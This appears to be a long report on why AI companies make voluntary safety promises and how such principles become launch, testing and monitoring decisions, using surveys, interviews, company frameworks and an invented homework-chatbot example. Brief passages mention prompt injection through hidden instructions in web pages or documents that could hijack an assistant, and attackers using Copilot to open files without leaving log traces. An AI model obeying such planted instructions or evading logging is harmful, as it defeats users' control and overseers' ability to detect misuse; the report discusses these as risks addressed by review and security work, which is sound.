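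The polls give some indirect evidence that the promises have not satisfied voters. An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, which Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported within weeks of the first White House commitments, found that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% favoured a federal agency to do so and 14% opposed one. Nearly three years and several more sets of promises later, most voters still preferred compulsory rules. But demand for a law might have been even higher without the promises. Models became far more capable over the same period, which could have hidden any reassurance the promises gave.

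One pattern in the AI Policy Institute poll does resemble forestalling. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative included guardrails on their AI systems. The 57% is not implausible, since a separate Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026 found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area and 21% in favour. Many people evidently support a drastic measure because the other choice is nothing, and a milder restraint can win them over, as the model assumes. But the milder restraint here was compulsory, and the poll didn't test whether a voluntary one would have won over as many people.

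Voluntary promises might reduce demand for a law by increasing trust in companies. In most of the statistical models in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted AI companies more tended to support regulation less, whether it was mild or strict. This is only a correlation, however, and people who dislike government in general might both trust companies and oppose regulation, regardless of any promises.

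Voluntary promises can also reassure only the people who know about them. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of the disputed model, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. If most adults know so little about a dispute that was in the news, few are likely to know what a safety framework promises. People who don't know are unlikely to stop wanting a law because of the framework. They are also unlikely to campaign for a law, even if they tell pollsters they want one, so companies may have little public pressure to forestall.

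Companies that hope to reduce support for regulation through voluntary rules may have more success with officials than with voters. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced officials' support for strict regulation too, and a company can explain its safety framework to a few hundred legislators and their staff much more easily than to the whole country. Polls of the public would measure almost none of this effect. A proper test would give officials accurate descriptions of AI companies' promises, randomly vary how many companies had joined and whether outsiders checked compliance, and then ask the officials which bills they would support.

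## What company staff say about the motives

Asking the people who work on a company's voluntary promises is the most direct way to find out why the company makes them. Unlike the economic models, interviews allow for mixed motives. But staff often see only part of a decision, and they may prefer an explanation that makes their employer look good.

Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024), in *Business Data Ethics*, asked 23 people about companies' motives between September 2017 and March 2019. Some were privacy officers, data ethics officers or lawyers at companies that used AI, and others were consultants, attorneys and think-tank staff who advised such companies. The interviews were mostly about software that draws conclusions from personal data, for example by predicting who will default on a credit card. They are better evidence about the early principles than about the promises companies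 later made for chatbots.

### Six reasons for going beyond the law

The interviewees gave six main reasons for doing more than the law required:

- Reputation: a harmful use of data could cost a company the trust of customers, regulators or business partners, even if it was legal. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook users' data without their consent to target voters, was fresh in people's minds.
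- Future law: companies expected regulation, and wanted to prevent it, shape it or be ready for it.
- Recruitment: data scientists were scarce, and some would leave a company whose use of data offended their values.
- Faster decisions: companies with no agreed way of judging a doubtful project tended to shelve it, and an ethics process let them decide.
- Competitive advantage: customers might prefer a responsible company, and ethical questions sometimes exposed faults that would have annoyed customers anyway.
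- Values: some interviewees felt strongly that their company acted on its beliefs.

The least familiar motive on this list is faster decisions. One adviser described companies that got only 30% or 40% of the value out of their data because the cautious people always won the argument. Such a company adopts an ethics process partly to do more with AI, which is nearly the opposite of the self-restraint in the forestalling model.

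In Ohio State News' *What is ‘ethical AI’ and how can companies achieve it?*, Hirsch and his co-author Piers Norris Turner write that companies act "largely for strategic reasons". This describes the list fairly, since five of the six motives serve the company's own interests. It is harder to defend as a claim about how much each motive matters because, according to the book, the interviews can't show which ones are most important.

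### Preventing, shaping or preparing for a law

Companies that adopt principles with future law in mind may have three aims, which should lead to different behaviour. A company may want to prevent a law by showing that the industry can control itself, or to shape the law by giving legislators a workable model to copy. It may also want to prepare for the law, so that it can comply more easily and cheaply than its competitors.

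| Aim | What the company should do | What would count against this aim |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a law | Restrain itself visibly, preferably alongside its rivals, before legislators act | It campaigns for a binding law |
| Shape a law | Publish detailed methods and support a law that resembles them | It keeps its methods secret |
| Prepare for a law | Build internal checks and records that match the expected rules | It publishes promises but builds nothing to carry them out |

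The forestalling model describes only the first aim. DuPont's early promise to stop making CFCs looks more like the second. A published safety framework could serve all three, since it shows restraint, gives legislators text they can borrow and gets the company's testing started. The lobbying that accompanies a framework is therefore better evidence of the company's aim than the framework itself.

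The interview evidence for this distinction is thin. Every quotation that Hirsch and colleagues print in support of the three aims comes from one interviewee, who advised a variety of businesses. That person was partly describing what "smart" companies would do rather than what any company did.

Their later survey of companies is inconclusive. Nearly 70% of respondents expected new state regulation within five years, and almost half expected federal regulation. Hirsch and colleagues report that respondents who expected a state law were more likely to work for companies with a policy on the risks of AI and large-scale data analysis. But the pattern is uneven, since 60% of those who strongly agreed that a state law was coming worked for companies with a policy, compared with 75% of those who agreed only somewhat and 50% of those who somewhat disagreed.

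By 2023, preparing for regulation seems to have become more important to companies than preventing it. For *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz surveyed people at American companies that year about the value of their responsible AI programmes, and received 75 usable replies. Respondents consistently rated being better prepared for regulation above influencing it or making it less likely. Some 94% said their company tracked legal developments that could affect its use of AI, and 59% said it had adopted ethical principles. *Responsible AI Management* suggests that companies had come to see regulation as inevitable.

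Another possible explanation is that the survey reached privacy officers, whose job is to get companies ready for new rules. Its main distributor, a professional association for privacy staff, emailed it to 35,000 people. Lobbyists try to prevent or shape rules, so a survey of them might have produced the opposite ranking. The question was also about value received rather than motive, so a company that had tried and failed to prevent a law would have reported little value from the attempt.

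The survey's broader ranking has the same problem. On average, respondents scored value highest for better products (2.90 on a five-level scale), lower for fulfilling corporate values (2.09) and lowest for employee relations (1.64). Companies may have discovered the benefit to their products only after starting a programme for some other reason.

### Pressure from outside

If reputation is a strong motive, companies under public pressure should be more likely to adopt policies than companies under none. Hirsch and colleagues tested this in their first survey, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020. They sent it to 246 companies through five trade associations and think tanks and received 51 replies, only 24 of them complete. They based their main results on the 31 respondents who said whether their company had a policy.

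| Type of company | Share with a policy | Comparison group | Share with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry has faced media pressure | 77% | Has not | 40% |
| Industry has faced pressure from advocacy groups | 75% | Has not | 50% |
| Industry has faced pressure from employees or investors | 80% | Has not | 58% |
| Sells mainly to consumers | 86% | Sells mainly to businesses | 57% |

All four differences are in the direction expected if companies were motivated by reputation, and the difference for media pressure is large, but none is statistically significant. There are so few companies that the 40% could represent as few as two out of five, and one different answer would have changed it a lot.

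The survey also can't show whether media pressure or the policies came first, because both grew over the same period. About half of the respondents said that media pressure on their industry began between 2015 and 2019, and almost three-quarters of those companies adopted their policies between 2016 and 2019. Newspapers may also have paid the most attention to the industries that used personal data most heavily, and those industries most needed a policy anyway.

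The sample probably makes companies look better than they were. Hirsch and colleagues point out that the companies had already chosen to join organisations concerned with privacy and data, and a company that had given these matters no thought was unlikely to answer. About 30% of the companies had more than 40,000 employees or more than $15 billion in revenue. A gift from Facebook helped pay for the research, and one from Cisco later paid for the 2023 survey, though none of this means that the respondents were lying.

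### Fear of bad press

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023, after ChatGPT had made generative AI a commercial priority. Ten were scientists or engineers, and half of the 16 worked for companies with more than 50,000 staff.

All 16 participants raised the fear of bad press. Good press mattered much less, with the one notable exception of a participant whose organisation wanted to live up to an ethics award. Six participants said a ready list of other companies' public failures was useful when they asked their own managers for support. One company's scandal can therefore improve safety work at another, if someone there is already trying to make the case for that work.

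Fear of bad press is likely to direct effort towards harms that make good news stories. One participant said that fairness and privacy got plenty of attention because people already knew about them, while accountability, transparency and effects on workers were "murkier". A company that worries mainly about headlines may neglect a serious harm that develops slowly or is hard to explain.

Fear of the press can also make companies say less. A participant at a social media company said the company worked on responsible AI but was too scared to talk about it, or to do anything that would make the work visible, in case critics found fault. This is only one person's account, but if such silence is common, a company's public promises are a poor guide to how much safety work it does.

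Seven participants said that publicity about other companies mistreating or disbanding their responsible AI teams gave their own employer a reason to set itself apart. One, from an electronics company, added that it was easier to compete with better-resourced rivals on responsibility than on generative AI. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that companies that can't afford the computing power for the largest models can compete on responsibility instead. That is plausible, but the participant's company had more than 50,000 employees, so the interview is weak evidence about small firms. Another participant warned that a company doesn't have to do much to appear responsible, because nobody agrees on what is enough.

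Preparing for a law and preventing one both came up again as aims. A participant in finance said their company already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Someone at an entertainment company thought businesses that did nothing voluntarily would probably face requirements that were harder to meet. A third participant saw a reason to wait, because efforts that go beyond the current law may conflict with a future one.

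### Arguments that persuade managers

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how to get companies to spend more on responsible AI, so they collected the arguments that had worked. The people who made those arguments may have had other motives. For example, an engineer who cares about fairness may talk about reputation because that gets a budget approved.

One manager whom Hirsch and colleagues interviewed similarly presented ethical questions as ways to improve the product, because teams tended to hear "ethics review" as an accusation. Interview answers may therefore be biased in two directions. Staff have a reason to exaggerate their company's values when talking to an outsider, but people who spend their working lives translating values into business language may also come to describe their own motives that way. Nine of Wang's participants said it was important for individuals to be good people,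 even though the interviews were about what motivates companies.

The most recent evidence has the same limitation. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. They identify four main ways in which staff hope to win more support for responsible AI:

- making the work easier;
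- stressing long-term profit and reputation;
- pointing to demand from users;
- citing present and future regulation.

Reputation and future law appear as motives in all of this research, which covers about eight years and many companies. The four don't include recruitment or values. Values may be missing because staff don't expect an appeal to them to win over a manager. The agreement between the 161 studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most used interviews and two were controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine studies included participants from Asia.

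The review also shows that American and British staff often first learned about responsible AI from their company's policies or from public debate, whereas staff in continental Europe more often mentioned EU regulation, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A "voluntary" principle at a German company may therefore have started as an extension of work the law already required.

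### Start-ups and their larger partners

Most of these interviewees worked for large companies. For *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI start-ups in early 2021. They contacted 3,790 and received 225 replies (about 6%). Of the start-ups that replied, 58% had ethical AI principles. The figure was almost the same, at 59%, in a larger survey with 376 replies, presented in *AI Startups and Ethics* (Impink, 2024).

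The 2021 survey links principles to a start-up's circumstances, not to founders' stated motives. Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles than comparable start-ups that did not. Start-ups that had already changed their staffing or deleted data because of GDPR were about 24 points more likely. The paper's abstract connects later-round funding with having principles, but in the main estimates start-ups with such funding were less likely to have them.

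The link with large technology companies has several possible explanations. A large company might require principles before sharing data, to limit its own liability, or it might teach its partners to write them. Start-ups that already have principles might also attract such partners more easily. Bessen and colleagues think start-ups probably follow norms set by technology firms or by their customers' industries. That fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations adopting what others regard as proper, but a start-up that needs a partner's data also has a commercial reason to follow those norms.

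Of the 93 start-ups that had principles, 37 said they had turned down business because of them, 33 had stopped using some training data and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half reported at least one of these actions. These are executives' accounts of their own firms, and Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these things might have happened without the principles. Still, refusing a sale is expensive for a young company, so it is better evidence of commitment than a statement of values.

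### Google in 2018

Google's adoption of AI principles is a useful check on what staff say, because much of the sequence is public. Google had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends. Google published the principles on 7 June 2018, about a week after Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had told staff the company would stop providing AI to the Pentagon. Business Insider's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* described them as a response to the conflict inside the company.

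In its announcement, Google wrote of feeling "a deep responsibility to get this right" and linked the principles to the long-term outlook in its founders' 2004 letter. It did not mention Maven or the staff letter. The announcement alone suggests that the principles came from the company's values, but based on the press reports, staff pressure looks like the immediate cause, at least of the timing.

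Staff pressure readily explains the promise not to build weapons in Google's AI principles, but it has no obvious connection with the principles on privacy or scientific excellence. Android Police (2018) argued that the document was really a response to questions about AI that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had raised in a letter the year before. If so, Google might have published principles even without the staff protest, which may have sped up their release and added the section on weapons. Other companies were publishing similar lists at the time, so Google could have copied much of the rest.

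Google's weapons promise covered only technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and it is debatable whether that includes software for sorting drone footage. In the same announcement, Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. This wording could have satisfied employees, reassured customers and protected future government contracts. Even a complete record of events would therefore not reveal a single motive, because people inside Google could have agreed on the text for different reasons.

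Hirsch's interviewees worried that individual data scientists would leave or refuse to join, whereas Google's employees organised to protest against Maven. None of Wang's 16 participants mentioned collective action in 2023, but that is weak evidence that it had stopped mattering. Even if they had been a random sample, their silence would be compatible with about one in six such employees thinking it important.

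But employees may really have had less power by then. Three of Wang's participants described hiring pauses, and employee relations ranked last among the benefits companies reported from their programmes in the 2023 survey. In Hirsch's interviews, engineers had influence because they were hard to replace. If promises made under staff pressure depend on that scarcity, companies should find them easier to drop when engineers become easier to replace. Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025 would fit this pattern, though changes in the market for military AI could explain it just as well.

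## How a principle becomes a decision about a product

A published principle makes a product safer only if somebody at the company uses it to change, delay or drop that product. Large AI companies try to do this in several steps. Staff turn the principle into a written requirement, list the harms the product could cause and test for them. Engineers add mitigations, and launch reviewers decide whether the product is good enough to release. Other staff then monitor the product and deal with problems.

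Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) is the most detailed account of such a chain from any company discussed here. The table shows roughly who acts at each step and what record they leave.

| Step | Who acts at Microsoft | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Company leadership | Public list of six principles |
| Written requirement | Policy, engineering and research staff, with oversight from a council that the president and chief technology officer lead | The Responsible AI Standard, a company rulebook |
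| List of harms | The product team, with the Office of Responsible AI in sensitive cases | Risk assessment |
| Tests and red-teaming | The product team, plus a central red team for high-impact products | Test results |
| Mitigations | The product team | Product documentation, partly public |
| Launch review | Assessment teams, plus a Sensitive Uses team for high-impact products | Review file |
| Monitoring | Product and security teams | Activity logs |
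| Incident response | The security response centre, with product and legal teams | Case file |

Most of these records stay inside the company. Outsiders can read the principles, an annual report and public cards describing some finished products, but seldom the test results behind a launch. This section therefore uses an invented example. Suppose a company has promised that its products are "safe for minors", and one of its teams wants to release a chatbot that helps children with homework.

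### Writing the requirement

Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019. It revised the Standard in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and has now rebuilt it entirely, with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams taking part. The new version has core requirements for every AI product and extra ones for particular situations, such as software that acts on a user's behalf.

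One of these extras, Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy, is the nearest real equivalent to "safe for minors". It applies to chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users between sessions. Teams must use techniques that stop the chatbot behaving like a person, set boundaries to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with it, and add stronger safeguards for young people. An engineer can do more with these requirements than with a principle about safety. For example, a chatbot that told a lonely teenager it had missed them would presumably break the policy. But Microsoft gives no figure for how often a chatbot may fail, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict the policy is.

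The invented team decides that no more than 0.5% of conversations, or one in 200, may contain a harmful answer. The phrase "safe for minors" doesn't imply that number. Many parents would want zero, which no current chatbot could guarantee, while an executive might accept a rate slightly lower than a competitor's.

### Listing the harms

The team also has to decide what "harmful" means. Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks, and its product teams concentrate on the ones that seem most relevant. For the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, developers focused on violence, nudity and child safety. For MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, they used a longer list that included help with cyberattacks. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the areas the company's content policies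 cover.

A good list of harms can change the design of a product. When Microsoft was developing Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, staff noticed that people often leave out important details. Someone might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. An answer could then be factually correct but dangerous for that person. The team therefore made the product ask follow-up questions. They would probably have missed the problem if they had tested only for false statements.

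Harms that are missing from the list may get no attention. Adobe's *AI ethics in action* describes an impact assessment designed to find features that could perpetuate harmful biases and stereotypes. A feature that produced convincing forgeries might do well on such an assessment, though Adobe may deal with forgery elsewhere. In the invented case, suppose the team lists sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and dangerous dares, but leaves out emotional dependence, which is hard to detect in a single conversation. The 0.5% ceiling would then not limit emotional dependence.

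### Testing the invented chatbot

The team runs 2,000 test conversations and finds a harmful answer in 35 of them, a failure rate of 1.75%. That is well over the ceiling, so engineers add a filter that checks each answer before the child sees it. The filter stops 28 of the 35 harmful answers and leaves seven, which lowers the failure rate to 0.35%, and the chatbot now seems to pass.

But another 2,000 conversations might easily produce four failures or eleven. A standard way to allow for this is to use a 95% upper bound, the highest true failure rate at which a result this good would still turn up one time in twenty. For seven failures in 2,000, it is about 0.66%. The team can launch if it compares the measured rate with the ceiling, but has to wait if it uses the upper bound. To pass using the upper bound, the chatbot could fail in at most four of the 2,000 conversations. If the measured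 rate stayed at 0.35%, the team would need about 6,300 conversations to bring the upper bound below 0.5%.

The mix of conversations matters just as much. Suppose half of the 2,000 are ordinary homework questions, and in the other half testers pretend to be children who are upset or trying to get around the rules. If all seven failures come from the second half, the failure rate there is 0.7%, which is over the ceiling in the conversations that matter most. The team could also add another 1,000 homework questions, none of which produces a harmful answer, and the chatbot would pass even the stricter rule without having become any safer.

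| What the team compares with the 0.5% ceiling | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate without the filter | 1.75% | Wait |
| Measured rate with the filter | 0.35% | Launch |
| Upper bound with the filter | 0.66% | Wait |
| Measured rate in difficult conversations only | 0.70% | Wait |
| Upper bound after adding 1,000 easy conversations | 0.44% | Launch |

All but the first row describe the same chatbot with the same filter. Grading can also change the result. If a second reader judged four more borderline answers harmful, the measured rate would be 0.55%, over the ceiling. A simple count also gives a crude joke the same weight as instructions for self-harm.

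Even a chatbot that passes can do a lot of harm once it has many users. In a million conversations like those in the test, a rate of 0.35% means 3,500 harmful answers, and the upper bound means about 6,600. If only 5% of real conversations are difficult, the estimate falls to 350. The company can't know which figure is closest until it knows how children use the product. Two companies equally sincere about protecting minors could make opposite decisions about this chatbot, because the principle doesn't determine the ceiling, the test set or how to treat uncertainty.

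### What companies publish about their tests

Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1 in much the same order. Staff first tried the model on its own, then turned on filters for both the user's request and the finished image. They tested it with requests designed to get past the filters, added more detectors, and repeated the tests on a public benchmark. For MAI-Image-2, they also reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand. They found very few that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and rated the risk as low.

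Microsoft doesn't say how many potentially harmful images the reviewers found or how many would have been too many. Even if they had found none in 2,000, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such images would be about 0.15%, or 1,500 per million. The manual check was only one of several tests, so the company's evidence was better than this calculation suggests, but readers can't tell whether "low" was the right rating.

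OpenAI sometimes applies something close to the upper-bound rule to dangerous capabilities. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

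This caution is sensible because testers who don't get a model to perform at its best will usually underestimate what a determined criminal could do with it. Anthropic's (2026) published history of its safety framework includes an admission from October 2024 that some of the company's tests had omitted basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

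### What mitigations cost

A filter blocks some harmless answers too. Suppose the hypothetical filter wrongly stops 2% of them. In a million conversations, it would catch about 14,000 harmful answers and block almost 20,000 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones might be replies to teenagers asking about puberty or how to report abuse. A requirement that only limits harmful answers gives engineers no reason to avoid blocking harmless ones, so they may keep making the filter stricter.

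Microsoft accepted a trade-off of this kind with MAI-Image-1. A request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce a picture of children, even though the user hadn't asked for any. Staff made the child-safety filter more sensitive. It then also blocked some acceptable images, but they decided the added safety justified this.

A company can also limit what a model learns. Microsoft filtered explicit violence and child sexual exploitation imagery out of the training data for its image models, which made them less likely to produce realistic images of either. With other subjects, filtering can also remove useful abilities. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a model's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. The model becomes less useful to security staff, who use the same skills to find weaknesses in their own systems. But if the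 developer's previous model scored only 30%, the new one is safer than it would have been without the filtering and still far better at hacking than the model it replaces. A launch reviewer's decision might therefore depend on which comparison they think is right.

If a company plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changing the training data has an advantage over adding a filter, because anyone can run a copy of the model without the filter. Adding knowledge that was left out of the training data is harder, although someone with the right data could do it by training the model further.

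### How products reach a launch review

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* is an undated one-page summary of a procedure with four stages:

- Intake: any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through upcoming research papers, product ideas and other projects. They identify the principles that apply.
- Analysis: reviewers weigh the scale of the likely benefits and harms, consult the company's specialists in areas such as privacy and security, and apply precedents from earlier reviews.
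- Adjustment: reviewers recommend technical tests and mitigations, and may consult outside advisers, such as human rights experts. The project then changes accordingly.
- Decision: reviewers decide whether the company should go ahead. If several products might be affected, a council of senior executives decides instead.

Each decision can become a precedent, which is a reasonable way to deal with vague principles. Once reviewers have decided how often a children's product may fail, the next team can start from that limit. Precedents can also preserve a bad decision, and they don't help with products unlike any reviewed before. Google compares its method to case law, but most company reviews are private, so outsiders can't challenge the reasoning as they can with a published court decision.

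Adobe's engineers submit an impact assessment form for every AI feature, and the company's ethics team uses it to find the features with the greatest potential impact. Those go to an AI Ethics Review Board, whose members come from different professions and backgrounds. Adobe says this focuses attention where it matters "without slowing down the pace of innovation", but doesn't say whether the board can stop a feature. The process depends on the engineers' own answers, since a feature that looks harmless on the form may never reach the board.

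Microsoft sorts its products in a similar way. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit their product. The company recently added checks on whether this sorting is accurate. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. At that rate, senior people can't have deliberated long over most of them.

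Products with higher stakes go to the Sensitive Uses team, which handled more than 450 cases in the same year. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as when software decides who gets healthcare first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict someone's human rights, as cameras in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

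The homework chatbot would probably qualify because of the risk of psychological injury.

Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through such a review because it acts on the user's behalf. The Sensitive Uses team and the company's red team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in a web page or document that could hijack the assistant. The finished product asks permission before sending or changing anything, unless the user has already given it, and refuses to assess individual employees' performance. The product team might have added some of these safety features without a review. Microsoft first released the assistant to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

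Microsoft also prohibits certain "restricted uses" when it deploys another company's AI. Fixed prohibitions like these leave less room for argument under deadline pressure. For all other uses, it's hard to judge how much power the reviewers had, because Microsoft gives the number of reviews but not how many products they rejected or sent back.

### Launch rules for the most capable models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that gave a few thousand children harmful advice would probably not trigger the launch rules in this or any other safety framework. Preventing less severe harm depends on the company's other procedures.

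OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous biological weapon, and it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards for Critical models, and it promises to halt further development of any such model until it has.

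The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Under its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning, which would be useful to a later investigator. OpenAI wrote this framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, so keeping this record is no longer purely voluntary.

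Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, then make the final decision together on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The first version of the policy included a pledge to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but the July 2026 version does not.

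The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The extra check is sensible because a company in a hurry will find this argument tempting.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every launch, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. At least 200 employees can read the full version. The company also promises to have outsiders check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. Those checks don't cover whether its decisions were good. In the chemical industry, similar checks on procedure made little measurable difference to emissions or accidents.

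Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a comparable rule. If a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels for misuse, the company may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. At the higher, "critical" levels, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe enough. Google DeepMind doesn't say who the governance function is. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin.

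| Company | Who makes the launch decision | Main record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Written justification for accepting the risk |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if marginal risk is a major argument | Risk Report, published with some redactions |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels |

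Google DeepMind may also take account of competitors. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker mitigations, Google DeepMind can count its own release as adding less risk. This is partly reasonable, because refusing to release a model prevents little harm if criminals can already use an equivalent. But it also lets one careless company lower the standard for the others. If a rival's homework chatbot failed 2% of the time, the invented chatbot's 0.35% failure rate would look good by comparison, but children would still receive the same 3,500 harmful answers.

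OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are far more specific than principles about which capabilities matter, but they define less precisely how much risk may remain at launch. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and Google DeepMind's "acceptable" leave much the same room for interpretation as "safe for minors", so a lot depends on who makes that judgement.

### Advice, vetoes and overrides

Suppose the reviewers of the homework chatbot want to wait because the upper bound is over the ceiling, but the head of the product wants to launch before the school year starts. The outcome depends on what powers the reviewers have.

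If reviewers are only advisers, the product head can launch over their objections. Teams may consult advisers earlier and more frankly because they can't block a launch, and many of their suggestions will be easy to adopt. But their position is weakest when safety conflicts with an important deadline, which is when a review matters most. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is formally advisory, but it advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the result. That probably makes its advice harder to ignore than advice to a single product team.

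Reviewers who can block a launch could insist on several thousand more test conversations. Google's reviewers seem to have this power when only one product is involved, and Anthropic's board and trust have it when marginal risk is a major argument. But a veto gives teams a reason to describe their products in ways that avoid a review. It may also make reviewers too cautious, because people will blame them for a harmful product but rarely for the benefits lost when a product is delayed.

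In the third design, reviewers can block a launch but executives can overrule them. Executives have the final say, as they do when reviewers only advise, but the launch stays blocked until an executive takes responsibility for lifting the block, rather than going ahead unless an executive stops it.

| Design | If executives do nothing | If executives disagree with the reviewers | Likely weakness |
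|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The launch goes ahead | Executives win | Advice is easy to ignore |
| Able to block | The launch waits | Reviewers win | Teams try to avoid review |
| Able to block, but executives can overrule | The launch waits | Executives win by signing an override | Overrides may become routine |

None of the companies described here fits the third design exactly. Google's executive council comes close, but it takes over decisions that affect several products and doesn't hear appeals against the reviewers. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving launches, but it is unclear whether this amounts to a veto, because the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive and Anthropic's procedure has no stated rule for disagreements between them.

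For most products, letting executives overrule a block in writing seems like a fair compromise. The chief executive of the invented company would have to sign a document acknowledging that the true failure rate might be 0.7%. Some people would hesitate to sign, especially if they expected a board member, regulator or court to read it one day. They would have little reason to hesitate if nobody outside the executive team would ever see the document. A veto that executives can't overrule makes more sense for the severe harms that safety frameworks cover, where a mistake could be impossible to undo.

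### After the launch

Before launch, the invented team's estimates ranged from 350 to 6,600 harmful answers per million conversations. Monitoring can narrow that range, but a child who gets bad advice may not recognise it, so a button for reporting problems will miss many cases. The company would have to examine samples of real conversations, which creates a privacy problem.

Companies can make this easier by releasing a product gradually. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health to a limited group of American adults, so the first users were reasonably similar to the people who had taken part in its research before the launch. The homework team would not have that assurance if it tested its chatbot only with adults pretending to be children.

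Monitoring also depends on keeping the right records. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the log where customers would normally look. A separate system had recorded the activity. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. Without the second set of records, the company would have had much less basis for concluding that it had found no sign of exploitation.

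Under OpenAI's response plan, staff assess how serious an incident is, contain it, look for the cause and check whether the law requires a report. They may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Google DeepMind sends any major change to a safety case back to its governance function, so a problem after launch can reopen the original decision.

Microsoft has written response plans for 13 kinds of incident. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and staff opened full AI safety or security cases for more than 600 of them. In the company's breakdown of cases by impact, 13% involved harm derived from AI and 28% were classed as "not a vulnerability". Some of these were probably false alarms, but Microsoft also links the 28% figure to confusion about which problems its classification covers.

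The list of harms drawn up at the start therefore also affects how complaints are handled. Suppose parents complain that their children have become emotionally dependent on the homework chatbot. The team never listed or tested for that harm, so the staff who handle complaints may have no category for it and close the case. The chatbot could stay within its 0.5% ceiling while the problem got worse.

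## What staff report about the power of reviews

Companies publish little about how often launch reviews stop or change a product, so the best evidence comes from the people involved. Researchers have interviewed both the responsible AI staff who raise objections and the product managers who hear them. A product manager decides what a product team works on and is responsible for getting it released.

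### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Most of them found product teams friendly, at least until a recommendation seemed likely to take extra time or money.

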